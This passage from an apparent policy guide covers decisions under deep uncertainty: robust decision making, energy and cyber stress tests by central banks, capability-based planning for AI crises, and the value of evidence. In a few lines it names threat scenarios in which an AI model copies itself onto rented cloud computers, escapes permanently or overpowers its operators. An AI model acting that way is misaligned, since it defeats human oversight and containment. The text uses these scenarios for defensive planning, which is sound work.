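The minister can reach a decision with any of the rules so far, but people who disagree about *q* may also disagree about which rule to use. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making to help such people choose a plan together without first agreeing on a forecast.

The idea grew partly out of an argument at RAND in 1982. As a British task force sailed towards the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the combat modellers among their colleagues to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their computer models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions. Lempert's answer is to use models to find out how a plan could fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still presents the aim as improving decisions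 rather than predictions.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a process of four steps, which the ministry could follow like this:

1. The officials agree on their goals, the plans to compare and the facts they are unsure about. They might decide that a plan fails if its expected loss is more than a chosen amount above that of the best plan.
2. Analysts run every plan through thousands of possible futures. They vary the chance of an energy shock, the chance of a cyber failure and the damage each would do, without deciding which combination is most likely.
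3. A computer searches the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. The officials compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses. They may choose one, or return to the first step with a new plan that deals with the weaknesses they have found.

Simple algebra is enough to find the best plan from the losses in the table, without a computer. If the chance of an energy shock is *p*, rather than fixed at 20%, and the chance of a cyber failure is *q*, the energy plan has the lowest expected loss when *q* is below a quarter of *p*, the cyber plan when *q* is above *p*, and the split plan in between. When *p* is 20%, the energy plan stops being the best once *q* rises above 5%.

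The officials can now debate whether one probability is more than a quarter of the other, a narrower question than the future of AI. They do not need an exact value for either. They can also check which assumptions move the threshold. If a cyber failure did twice as much damage under every plan, the energy plan would lose its lead at 2.5%, so an expert on payment systems might contribute as much as an expert on AI.

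Lempert and colleagues look for plans that do reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if they are seldom the best. Suppose *p* is again 20% and the officials would accept an expected loss up to £4 billion above the lowest available. The energy plan meets this standard when *q* is below 10%, and the cyber plan meets it when *q* is above about 7%. The split plan meets it for every value from zero to 33%. Officials who thought *q* was 1%, 10% or 30% could all accept the split plan without changing their minds about AI.

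### Planning for a drier Colorado River

The method has had a large practical test in the south-western United States. The Colorado River provides water and power to nearly 40 million people, and seven states share it under rules that date from 1922. In 2010 those states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, began to study whether the river could meet their needs until 2060. Nobody could give reliable probabilities for the future climate or demand for water.

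The team combined many possible patterns of river flow with six demand scenarios and two reservoir operation scenarios to produce 23,508 futures. They tested existing policy in each. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

Existing policy failed in many of the futures. The computer search found that the downstream states were vulnerable if the river's long-term flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. These conditions had already occurred in the historical record. The climate projections were all at least 2°F warmer, and in them slightly more rain and snow than usual would not always prevent these conditions.

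The states then compared four packages of measures, including water conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In futures where the supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more weight on the environment cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. The states could act on these results without agreeing on a climate forecast, and they went ahead with developing measures that were likely to cause little regret.

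Follow-up research found that all four packages would probably be inadequate if there was about a 30% chance of a severe decline in supply. The region would then need bigger changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water. Like the 5% threshold for the energy plan, this gave people a specific condition to argue about.

It is harder to show that the method led to better decisions, because no one can observe how the Colorado River would have fared under traditional planning. Ten years after the study, *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) described the continuing drought's severity and length as unexpected. The team had tested plans against long droughts, but identifying the conditions under which plans would fail did not increase the water supply or make it easy for the states to agree on who should use less.

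### Where judgement returns

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) noted that robust decision making was too new to have a track record in long-term policy, so its appeal had to rest mainly on theory. They found nothing in Lempert and colleagues' work that defines how small a regret has to be to count as small, which presumably leaves the decision to the people using the method. The £4 billion limit in the ministry's example was arbitrary. With a limit of £3 billion, the split plan would no longer be acceptable when *q* was close to zero.

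Mogensen and Thorstad also suspect that the method reintroduces probabilities. A plan that does well in most futures is attractive only if those futures matter about equally, which is close to assuming that they are equally likely. An early study by Lempert and a colleague compared climate policies in 1,611 futures, and a reader who counts the futures in which a policy succeeds in effect gives each the same weight. Mogensen and Thorstad consider some replies but think this objection is hard to escape when analysts count futures.

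The ministry would face the same difficulty. If the officials consider values of *q* from zero to 30%, the split plan is acceptable at every value. If they consider every value up to 80%, the cyber plan is acceptable over a range more than twice as wide. Few people would give a 70% chance of a cyber failure the same weight as a 3% chance, but leaving out the 70% chance is a judgement about probability.

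The results also depend on the loss estimates that the officials accepted at the start. If the split plan's losses were halfway between those of the other two, it would lose £65 billion in an energy shock and £155 billion in a cyber failure. It would then never have the lowest expected loss, and its largest regret would be £55 billion, so the cyber plan would be the minimax regret choice. The case for splitting the money therefore depends on evidence that the first few billion pounds achieve more than the last few. Engineers and security specialists can examine that evidence without settling the value of *q*.

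Measuring losses in money also obscures who suffers them. An energy shock might do most harm to poor households in winter, while a cyber failure might mainly hit banks and their shareholders, or stop benefit payments. Ministers have to decide whether a billion-pound loss is equally bad in each case.

These judgements are easier to challenge when a minister makes them openly. The minister should choose the rule before seeing which plan it favours, and ask officials to report the thresholds with the recommendation. A minister who then chose the cyber plan would have to argue that *q* was above 20%, or accept a higher expected loss to limit the worst possible loss. Someone who preferred the energy plan would have to defend a value of *q* below 5%, or explain why the losses in the table were wrong. If their estimates fell on either side of a threshold, they could also fund research to narrow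 the gap.

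## Stress tests for severe and combined shocks

An energy shock and a cyber failure can trigger or worsen each other, so protection against one may also limit the damage from the other. The finance ministry choosing between the energy, cyber and split plans assumed that the two would not both happen, which made protection against each seem to compete for the same £10 billion. Central banks look for links between shocks with stress tests, which calculate whether institutions would survive a specified severe scenario.

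### The chance of both at once

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an energy shock and a 5% chance of a cyber failure. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 20% × 5%, or 1%. Now suppose a war that cuts off oil also makes hostile governments more willing to attack banks, so that the chance of a cyber failure rises to 15% if there is an energy shock. The chance of both is then 20% × 15%, or 3%.

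| Outcome | Independent | Energy shock makes cyber failure likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76% | 78% |
| Energy shock only | 19% | 17% |
| Cyber failure only | 4% | 2% |
| Both | 1% | 3% |

In both columns, the total chance of an energy shock is 20% and the total chance of a cyber failure is 5%. A risk register that scores each threat separately would look the same for both columns, even though the two events are three times as likely to happen together in one column as in the other.

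Officials also need to ask experts whether their estimates assume there is no energy shock. An expert who puts the chance of a cyber failure at 5% may be assuming this. If an energy shock has a 20% chance of occurring, and a cyber failure has a 15% chance with an energy shock and a 5% chance without one, the overall chance of a cyber failure is 7%. For the overall chance to be 5%, the chance without an energy shock would have to be only 2.5%.

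The link between the two disasters affects the ministry's choice only if they do more damage together than they would separately. With a 5% chance of a cyber failure, the energy plan and the split plan each had an expected loss of £26 billion, and they still tie if the losses simply add up, however strong the link. But fuel importers cannot buy replacement cargoes if they cannot make payments. Suppose this adds £100 billion to the cost of a double disaster under the energy plan, and £50 billion under the split plan, which keeps some payments running. The split plan's expected loss is then lower by £0.5 billion if the chance of both disasters is 1%, and by £1.5 billion if it is 3%.

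The 15% is as open to dispute as any other figure for AI risk. But the chance of both events happening cannot exceed the chance of the rarer one, so it must be between zero and 5%. The split plan's lead is therefore between zero and £2.5 billion, and officials can use that range without agreeing on how strongly war encourages hacking.

### How one shock can lead to the other

War gives hostile states a reason to attack banks, and frontier AI makes such attacks cheaper. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, examined this change in July in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Its evidence includes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the UK's AI Security Institute designed. Models from late 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average, while the newest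 models could finish it.

Rivalry between states can also weaken defences. EU institutions received access to restricted models later than American institutions did, and Anthropic then withdrew its latest models from the EU institutions, citing US export controls. The ESRB worried that governments could use access as geopolitical leverage. A diplomatic dispute might then deprive European banks of their best tools for finding software flaws just as attacks increased.

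Energy prices affect AI through interest rates, because the rate rises that followed the war also make borrowing for data centres more expensive. The Bank of England estimated that the largest technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

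BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* cited industry forecasts that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the AI firms, mostly as debt. On $2.5 trillion of debt, each extra percentage point of interest would cost $25 billion a year. The biggest technology firms could probably absorb their share, but a data-centre operator with large loans and few customers might not.

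Frontier AI also makes banks' dependence on the same few suppliers more dangerous, because it leaves less time to repair a shared flaw. Software makers have often had up to 90 days to repair a serious flaw before its discoverer made it public. The ESRB reported that current models can work out how to exploit a known flaw in well under a day, partly by studying the repair. Banks therefore have to install repairs quickly, with less time to test them, and a faulty repair can cause an outage without any attacker. By some estimates, the CrowdStrike software failure of July 2024 cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion.

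High public debt limits how governments can respond to either a geopolitical or a technological shock. A government that has already borrowed for energy relief may have to pay more to borrow again after a cyberattack. The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 that rising government debt was reducing the capacity to respond to future shocks.

### What the central banks measured

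The Bank of England concluded that these developments increase the risk of several vulnerabilities turning into actual problems at the same time. Its overall summary gives no probability for this.

The Bank's best evidence concerned energy prices and interest rates. Yields on government bonds, which determine what governments pay to borrow, were close to two-decade highs in several advanced economies. The Bank attributed the rise in UK yields mainly to investors expecting higher official interest rates because of energy prices and resilient growth. In France, fiscal and political uncertainty contributed more. Traders told the Bank that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had also pushed French yields up, though such reports are weaker evidence than prices.

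The Bank estimated how much AI companies are borrowing and described the danger. The $305 billion figure measures borrowing by the largest firms, but it doesn't show how many projects would stop if interest rates rose by another point, or which lenders would lose money. The Bank called the financing increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which helps to explain why these effects are difficult to calculate. It also thought that AI companies' demand for capital might be raising interest rates worldwide, so their borrowing may affect rates as well as being affected by them.

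The figures on cyber risk are based on opinions. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88% of the financial firms that responded to a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The result combines "moderate" with "high" and does not show how much more likely an attack becomes during a war.

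The ECB's review, published eight days earlier, covered similar topics. Its clearest estimate was of how lost oil supply would lead to bad bank loans. On AI and geopolitics, it described a scenario in which investors lose confidence in AI and share prices fall abruptly at a time of high international tension. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reported that euro area investors are exposed partly because technology firms have been borrowing in euros to pay for AI infrastructure.

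The ECB also described how unequal access to advanced models and dependence on outside suppliers expose even well-defended banks to cyberattacks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). The Dutch central bank had warned in the spring that geopolitical, cyber and market risks were compounding one another, according to GRC Report's *Dutch Central Bank Warns Cyber Threats, Private Credit & Geopolitical Conflict*. These institutions share data and sit on the same committees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

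Events in 2026 also provide some evidence against strong links. An energy shock, a rise in AI-assisted attacks and repeated swings in AI share prices all occurred that year, yet the euro area economy grew by 0.4% in the third quarter. The Bank of England found that trouble in French bonds had spread little to other markets, and that UK government bonds were trading normally. Moderate trouble evidently does not always spread, but nobody has yet seen AI investment fall sharply while energy prices were still high.

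### Starting from the scenario

An ordinary bank stress test starts with a set of bad events and calculates how much capital a bank would have left after them. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Supervisors compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one.

The UK's 2025 stress test used a scenario in which the economy shrank by 5%, unemployment doubled, and house prices fell by 28%, according to FF News. The Bank of England and the participating banks both estimated the results. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) indicates that they had to work out losses on loans and trading, changes in interest income, and how managers would respond.

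Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and £14 billion of capital, a ratio of 14%. In the scenario it loses £5 billion on loans and £1 billion on trading, but earns £2 billion from its other business. It ends with £10 billion of capital, or 10%. If the supervisor's minimum for the test is 8%, the bank passes.

Like the IMF's scenarios, the test doesn't require an estimate of how likely the scenario is, but its result applies only to the events in that scenario. A bank could pass comfortably and still be unable to make payments for a week after a cyberattack.

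### Starting from the damage

A reverse stress test starts with a failure, or a chosen amount of damage, and works backward to identify possible causes. The ECB used this method in 2026 because geopolitical events can harm banks in many different ways. For example, the same war is unlikely to threaten both a lender to farmers and a bank that trades currencies.

In ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), 110 banks had to find a geopolitical scenario that would reduce their capital ratio by at least three percentage points. For the bank in the example above, the ratio would fall from 14% to 11% or lower. A bank might start with a trade embargo, find that it lowers the ratio by only one point, then add higher energy prices and a recession until the total drop reached three points.

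The ECB based the three-point target on past crises. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median fall in EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. A three-point loss is therefore serious, but well short of failure for most banks. Finding out what would make a bank fail would require a larger target, and about 20% of the banks chose one.

Banks could combine up to five events, and they chose very different ones. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose a wider war in Ukraine, a break in trade between China and the US, or tension around Taiwan. These answers are not forecasts, because the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to it, not the most likely one.

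Of the 110 banks, 86 listed cyberattacks among the operational problems their geopolitical scenario could bring, and 57 ranked them first. But the three-point target did not include operational losses, so a bank could name a cyberattack without estimating its cost. Several of the other 24 banks assumed attacks on power grids or similar infrastructure and counted the damage as loans customers could not repay.

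The most useful results were about the banks' rescue plans. 59% would suspend or cut dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new business, and 40% would sell loans or other assets. Each plan seems reasonable for one bank acting alone, but if 44 banks tried to sell loans in the same month, they would struggle to find buyers. A bank that planned to sell £1 billion of loans at a 5% discount would expect to lose £50 million, but it would lose £200 million if the discount were 20%. If half the banks stopped new lending, more of their customers would go bankrupt. ECB Banking Supervision judged some of the plans overly optimistic for this reason.

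Some banks' scenarios also combined large capital losses with hardly any strain on cash. The typical bank's holdings of cash and easily sold assets fell from 186% of the regulatory minimum to 163% after a year. In real crises, depositors and lenders often withdraw money when they hear that a bank is making losses, so scenarios without such withdrawals probably understate the damage.

The ECB did not let banks assume any new government support, which was sensible given the state of public finances in 2026. Banks could still assume that central banks would change interest rates.

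### Testing for a tolerable outage

A bank with billions in spare capital still cannot pay wages if it has lost its account records, so a test of cyber resilience has to measure how long recovery takes as well as how much money is lost. A report from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describes two ways of testing. Supervisors can add a cyberattack to an ordinary stress test and count the financial losses, or run a separate cyber test.

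The Bank of England runs separate tests based on an impact tolerance, which MoneyAge's *Banks to be subjected to ‘cyber stress tests’* describes as the time within which a firm must restore a key service. For payments, the benchmark is broadly the end of the day they are due. A bank meets this benchmark if it restarts after six hours and clears its backlog by midnight, but not if it restarts the next morning, even if it loses the same amount of money.

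The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes three rounds of these tests.

| Round | Scenario | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Corrupted data in a retail payments scheme | Firms need ways to limit harm, such as offering credit, as well as other ways to pay |
| 2024 | Suspected attack on the settlement of large transactions | Firms need to understand how disconnecting from one another affects the system |
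| 2026 | Failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers | Due in summer 2027 |

The Bank of England's 2022 stress test involved corrupted data, which poses a different problem from a simple breakdown. A bank that restarts before checking its records might pay the wrong people, so restarting late can be safer. Offering customers credit would let them buy food or pay rent while engineers checked the data. After the test, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, revised its tolerance for disruption to payments.

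The Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test had three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, participants were experienced at modelling scenarios but did not fully understand the committee's tolerance for disruption or how it could lead to financial instability. When one bank may be under attack, others protect themselves by cutting their connections to it. If enough of them do this, payments stop even though most banks are working normally.

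Regulation Tomorrow's *thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) adds that large payments between financial firms may be too complex and specialised to move to another provider. A clearing house cannot easily replace the system that settles its trades, whereas a household whose bank is offline can perhaps use another card.

The Bank plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 test. An exercise in December 2026 was to examine how the authorities would coordinate their response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents. The exercise is closer to a combined shock than the earlier tests, although Business Quarter does not mention an energy crisis or a fall in share prices as part of it.

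### What a test can do without probabilities

These tests help under deep uncertainty because some of their findings are true however likely the shock is. Forty-four banks cannot all sell loans easily at the same time, whether the chance of a crisis is 1% or 20%. Large payments are hard to reroute whether or not AI makes attacks more common. A ministry can start to fix such weaknesses without deciding which expert is right about AI.

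Stress tests don't show how much to spend on the fixes, though, and someone still has to choose the scenarios. The three-point target came from past crises, and the ordinary test's 5% fall in output reflects a judgement about what is severe but still possible. Like the risk register's reasonable worst case, those numbers leave out anything more extreme. The reverse test allows for more surprises, but only those that the bank's staff can imagine and its models can price. The ECB noted that a bank which needs an implausibly large shock to reach the target may be very safe, or may have a model that barely responds to shocks.

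The ESRB wrote three cyber scenarios and explicitly assigned no likelihood to them. In the mildest, criminals use frontier models to rob smaller institutions, several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage, and the authorities have to wind up or restructure one bank. The most severe disrupts the whole financial system. Testing the mildest scenario would show supervisors which firms are weak, but they would also need to test the most severe one to learn about shared systems.

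A stress test's assumptions can also become outdated before its findings are published. The Bank of England launched its cloud test in April 2026 and will publish the findings in summer 2027. The AI models available to attackers improved greatly in a few months of 2026, so any assumption about how fast an attack spreads could be out of date by then, although the findings on who depends on which supplier may still be accurate.

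Outsiders will also find the tests hard to check. According to the Bank for International Settlements report, authorities have limited experience with cyber stress tests and publish very little about them, because detailed results could help attackers. A minister can ask to see the confidential results, but parliaments and journalists usually have to trust the supervisor's account.

### Recognising a weak test

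A test that applies one shock at a time can pass banks that would fail in a combined crisis. Suppose a bank starts with a capital ratio of 14% and must stay above 10%. An energy shock that lowers the ratio by 2.5 points leaves it at 11.5%, and a fall in AI shares that lowers it by 2 points leaves it at 12%, so the bank passes both tests. Together the shocks would leave it at 9.5%, even if neither made the other worse. A cyber test can miss similar problems. Data centres often rely on diesel generators when the power fails, and a plan to run them for ten days is less convincing if a war has made diesel scarce.

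Assumptions about outside help are often harder to spot. A bank may exclude a government rescue, as the ECB required, but still depend on investors to buy new shares, rival banks to buy its loans, or a cloud company to restore its service within hours. Readers should ask who would provide each form of help and whether the same crisis would stop them. The ECB found that 22% of banks planned to raise capital or issue shares, which is difficult during a market crash.

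Missing data from suppliers is the most serious weakness in tests of shared technology. The Bank of England invites important financial firms to take part voluntarily, and companies it does not regulate can join as observers and advisers. A cloud company in that role may offer expertise without revealing how its systems fail or which customers it would restore first. EU financial firms must keep registers of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warned that these may miss the suppliers' own suppliers, and that some institutions are exempt. So two banks may believe their backups are independent when both run in the same building.

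## Spending the budget and revising it as evidence arrives

Stress tests can show a finance minister which weaknesses to repair, but the minister still has to decide what to pay for first and when to change the plan. When experts dispute the probabilities, the minister can reasonably start with measures that help in many scenarios and leave those against a single threat until last.

### An order of spending

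| Order | What to buy | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities useful in many scenarios | A backup way to pay wages and benefits | Different disasters have similar consequences |
| 2 | Cheap protection against the worst cases | Offline copies of bank records | The protection would still work in an extreme disaster |
| 3 | Better evidence | Tests of what AI models can do | The results could change the plan and will arrive in time |
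| 4 | Measures against one threat | Fuel storage | The threat is likely enough to justify the cost |

A backup payment system would help after a hostile state's attack, a faulty software update or a break-in by an AI agent, so officials can agree to buy one without agreeing on which of these will happen. They need to check that the backup is separate from the main system, because if both run on the same cloud service, the backup will fail in some of the scenarios that justified buying it.

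Deciding whether to fund protection against the worst cases requires a rough calculation. For example, a £50 million measure that guards against a £2 trillion loss pays for itself on average if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 40,000. The minister does not have to know the overall chance of the loss, but someone has to explain why the measure would lower it by that much.

Spending on evidence comes before spending on measures that address only one threat, because a ministry cannot recover the money it spends on a fuel depot it turns out not to need. This order does not determine how the budget is divided. Tests and research are usually cheap, so fuel storage could still take most of it.

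This order of spending does not apply to well-measured dangers or to relief for people already suffering from a shock. If a ministry can show from past data that £1 spent on gas storage prevents £3 of losses, it should not have to make more speculative purchases first.

### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning is a way to find the most widely useful measures. Planners list what a government would need to do in many different crises, then prepare the abilities that come up most often instead of planning for the most likely crisis. Defence planners have used this approach for more than two decades. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI in a small pilot, described in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.

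One example is an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without estimating how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down.

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class, they picked three axes with two options each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The axes for cyber threats were whether someone intended the harm, whether a few people or many had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. One combination is a deliberate attack by a small group using autonomous agents. Another is an accident with widely available tools whose users approve each important action.

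Sampling this way makes it harder for planners to fill the list with whatever worries them most at the time. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an earlier US planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing the deployment of a model, and listed 65. For each capability in each scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario called for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Governments can apply different decision rules to the same ratings.

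| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

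Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries, came first or close to it under most of the rules, since coordination helps a little in almost every crisis. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination rarely ends a crisis. Mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of the 28 scenarios (about one), while containing a deployed model was decisive in 32% (about nine).

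These results are very tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the five count any capability that is at least partly effective. Under the only rule with a stricter test, a different capability came first. The worst-case results depend on seven scenarios, so changing the rating in one would move a capability's score by 14 percentage points.

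Leaving out probabilities does not remove the need for judgement either. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that even when every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. Their library also contains no blockades or energy shocks, so a ministry comparing AI risks with the risk of war would have to add some before it could tell which capabilities would help with both.

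Their main practical advice is cheap enough to follow anyway. They suggest governments choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, and check which contacts they already have with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. They cite research by the British think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 rather than beforehand.

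### The UK's National Capabilities Assessment

The UK already does something similar for other emergencies. Its National Capabilities Assessment checks how well the government could respond to the reasonable worst cases it plans for. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. The Cabinet Office says a dedicated team challenged the assessment for the first time, with support from the Government Office for Science.

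The assessment is internal, and very little about its results is public. The Cabinet Office wrote in July that the government was addressing the "systemic findings", which suggests weaknesses common to several capabilities, but it did not name any. It gave slightly more detail about a separate assessment of local emergency planners, which has covered fuel shortages, cyber incidents, telecoms failures and other subjects since 2024. That work helped departments find gaps between local and national plans.

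Since the UK risk register lists no acute AI emergency, a department could do well in the national assessment without anyone asking whether it could cut off a runaway AI agent. Mengesha and colleagues think the assessment has the right procedures but lacks AI scenarios. They called it the only way the UK currently has to prepare for an acute AI emergency, though the government has since announced its unit for uncontrolled AI systems.

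The UK government's *Module 1 Implementation Update UKG UK COVID 19 Inquiry Response* describes how the Cabinet Office compared existing plans and capabilities with the knock-on effects of emergencies to find gaps. This comparison is probably more useful for a combined energy and cyber crisis than 23 separate scores, because two departments might each count on the same engineers, generators or fuel.

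### Resilience and its limits

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader case for spending on general preparedness. They favour a range of defences against AI risks, including alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. The UK government defines resilience as everything from anticipating a disruption to recovering from it.

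They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, one company's precautions cannot keep a dangerous ability from everyone who might misuse it, and society has to be able to withstand some misuse. They also think the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than the technology does, which leaves time to adapt. Two of them made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

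A finance ministry has another reason to like this argument, since the same money can also protect against war. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 support it too, because ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those the NCSC had seen.

Critics can object that resilience assumes people will still be able to notice the problem, respond and rebuild. An AI system far more capable than its operators might prevent this, and society could not recover from a disaster that killed nearly everyone. General preparedness might help very little in these cases, even if it worked well against ordinary attacks.

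The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this objection some support. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, and the raters judged that the response would fail if any one were missing. If each of the 12 had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, all of them would work only 54% of the time. The capabilities that only the most extreme scenarios required were all forms of containment, such as cutting off computing power. A government that buys only what is useful in most crises could lack them.

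Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) raise a more immediate problem in *Load-Bearing*, warning that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. If a power company's normal and emergency controls both depend on the same AI model, a fault in that model could affect both.

Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This is useful evidence about those agents, but it could soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Until it is clearer whether AI can automate AI research, it makes sense to pay for general resilience first and set aside some money for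 containment, because better backups will not provide containment.

### How much better evidence is worth

The ministry choosing between the energy, cyber and split plans can calculate how much it should pay for evidence. Suppose officials think *q*, the chance of a cyber failure, is equally likely to be 1% or 25%. The table shows each plan's expected loss in billions of pounds.

| Plan | If *q* is 1% | If *q* is 25% | Average |
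|---|---|---|---|
| Energy plan (A) | 18 | 66 | 42 |
| Cyber plan (B) | 26.9 | 48.5 | 37.7 |
| Split plan (C) | 21.2 | 50 | 35.6 |

If the officials have to choose now, the split plan is best, with an expected loss of £35.6 billion. If they could learn *q* first, they would choose the energy plan at 1% and the cyber plan at 25%. Their expected loss would then be the average of £18 billion and £48.5 billion, or £33.25 billion. Learning *q* before choosing is therefore worth up to £2.35 billion.

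Evidence is valuable only if it could change the decision. Learning whether *q* was 7% or 15% would have no value, because the split plan is best at both.

Real evidence can also be wrong, and its value falls quickly as the chance of error rises. Suppose a study reports whether *q* is high or low and is equally likely to be right in either case.

| Chance that the study is right | Value of the study |
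|---|---|
| 100% | £2.35 billion |
| 95% | £1.69 billion |
| 90% | £1.03 billion |
| 80% | £0.03 billion |

After a reassuring result from the 80% study, the officials' estimate of *q* would be 5.8%, and the split plan would still be best. After a worrying result, the estimate would be 20.2%, and the cyber plan would be only slightly better than the split plan. So the 80% study would hardly affect the loss, even though it is right four times out of five. A ministry might do better to fund one thorough study than several weak ones that share the same flaws.

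### When waiting costs too much

The £2.35 billion benefit depends on the answer arriving before either disaster can happen. A ministry that waits has no protection in the meantime. In the earlier loss table, an energy shock costs £90 billion under the cyber plan, which spends nothing on energy, and a cyber failure costs £210 billion under the energy plan, which spends nothing on cyber protection. Both figures include the £10 billion spent on the plan, so the losses with no protection would be £80 billion and £200 billion. If the plans last ten years and the risks are spread evenly over that time, waiting one year for a perfect answer would reduce the benefit to about £0.5 billion. The benefit would disappear after about 15 months, and waiting two years would leave the ministry about £1.4 billion worse off than if it had bought the split plan immediately.

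Once a ministry has built an oil tank, it can't move that money to security engineers, which is a reason to wait for better evidence before spending. But if a bank loses its only records or an AI system escapes for good, better evidence a year later will not undo the damage. When a disaster would be permanent and a precaution is cheap, a ministry should usually take the precaution while it studies the danger.

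The ministry could immediately order the backups and fuel supplies that it would want in either case, hold back the rest of the money, and decide how to spend it when the study is finished. This works only if the finance ministry lets departments keep unspent money. Otherwise, they will have a reason to spend it before the evidence arrives.

### Signposts and if-then commitments

A signpost is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that triggers a change of plan. For instance, a ministry might decide to buy more fuel if emergency stocks fall below 60 days of imports. It has to know who will measure the stocks and where the money will come from, but it doesn't have to predict when the shortfall will happen.

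Some AI companies have adopted a version of this called if-then commitments, in which they promise to take particular safety or security measures if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. The tests work as tripwires rather than forecasts. Mengesha and colleagues note that the idea's original proponents had nation states in mind, and that a state's commitment needs people, legal powers and resources in place before anyone crosses the threshold.

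They also describe why such promises can fail. AI companies' thresholds differ, outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a company has crossed one, and competition discourages a company from slowing down alone. Anthropic's February 2026 policy made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. People can also argue about whether a threshold has been reached until it is too late to act.

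A signpost is most useful when it is tied to a decision. The ministry should move from the energy plan to the split plan when *q* passes 5%, and to the cyber plan when it passes 20%. Suppose officials start with an estimate of 3%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a sign would justify the split plan if it were at least about 1.7 times as likely to appear when a cyber failure is coming as when one is not. It would justify the cyber plan if it were at least about eight times as likely. A modest warning is therefore enough for a partial change, but officials should want much stronger evidence before putting all the money into cyber protection.

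The sign also has to appear early enough to leave time to respond. The newest AI models can already finish the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, so a government that chose this as its sign in 2025 might have seen it appear before recruiting anyone to respond. An earlier sign, such as completing half of the steps, would have caused more false alarms but left more time. The response to an early sign should be cheap and reversible, such as an emergency exercise, and larger spending should wait for stronger evidence.

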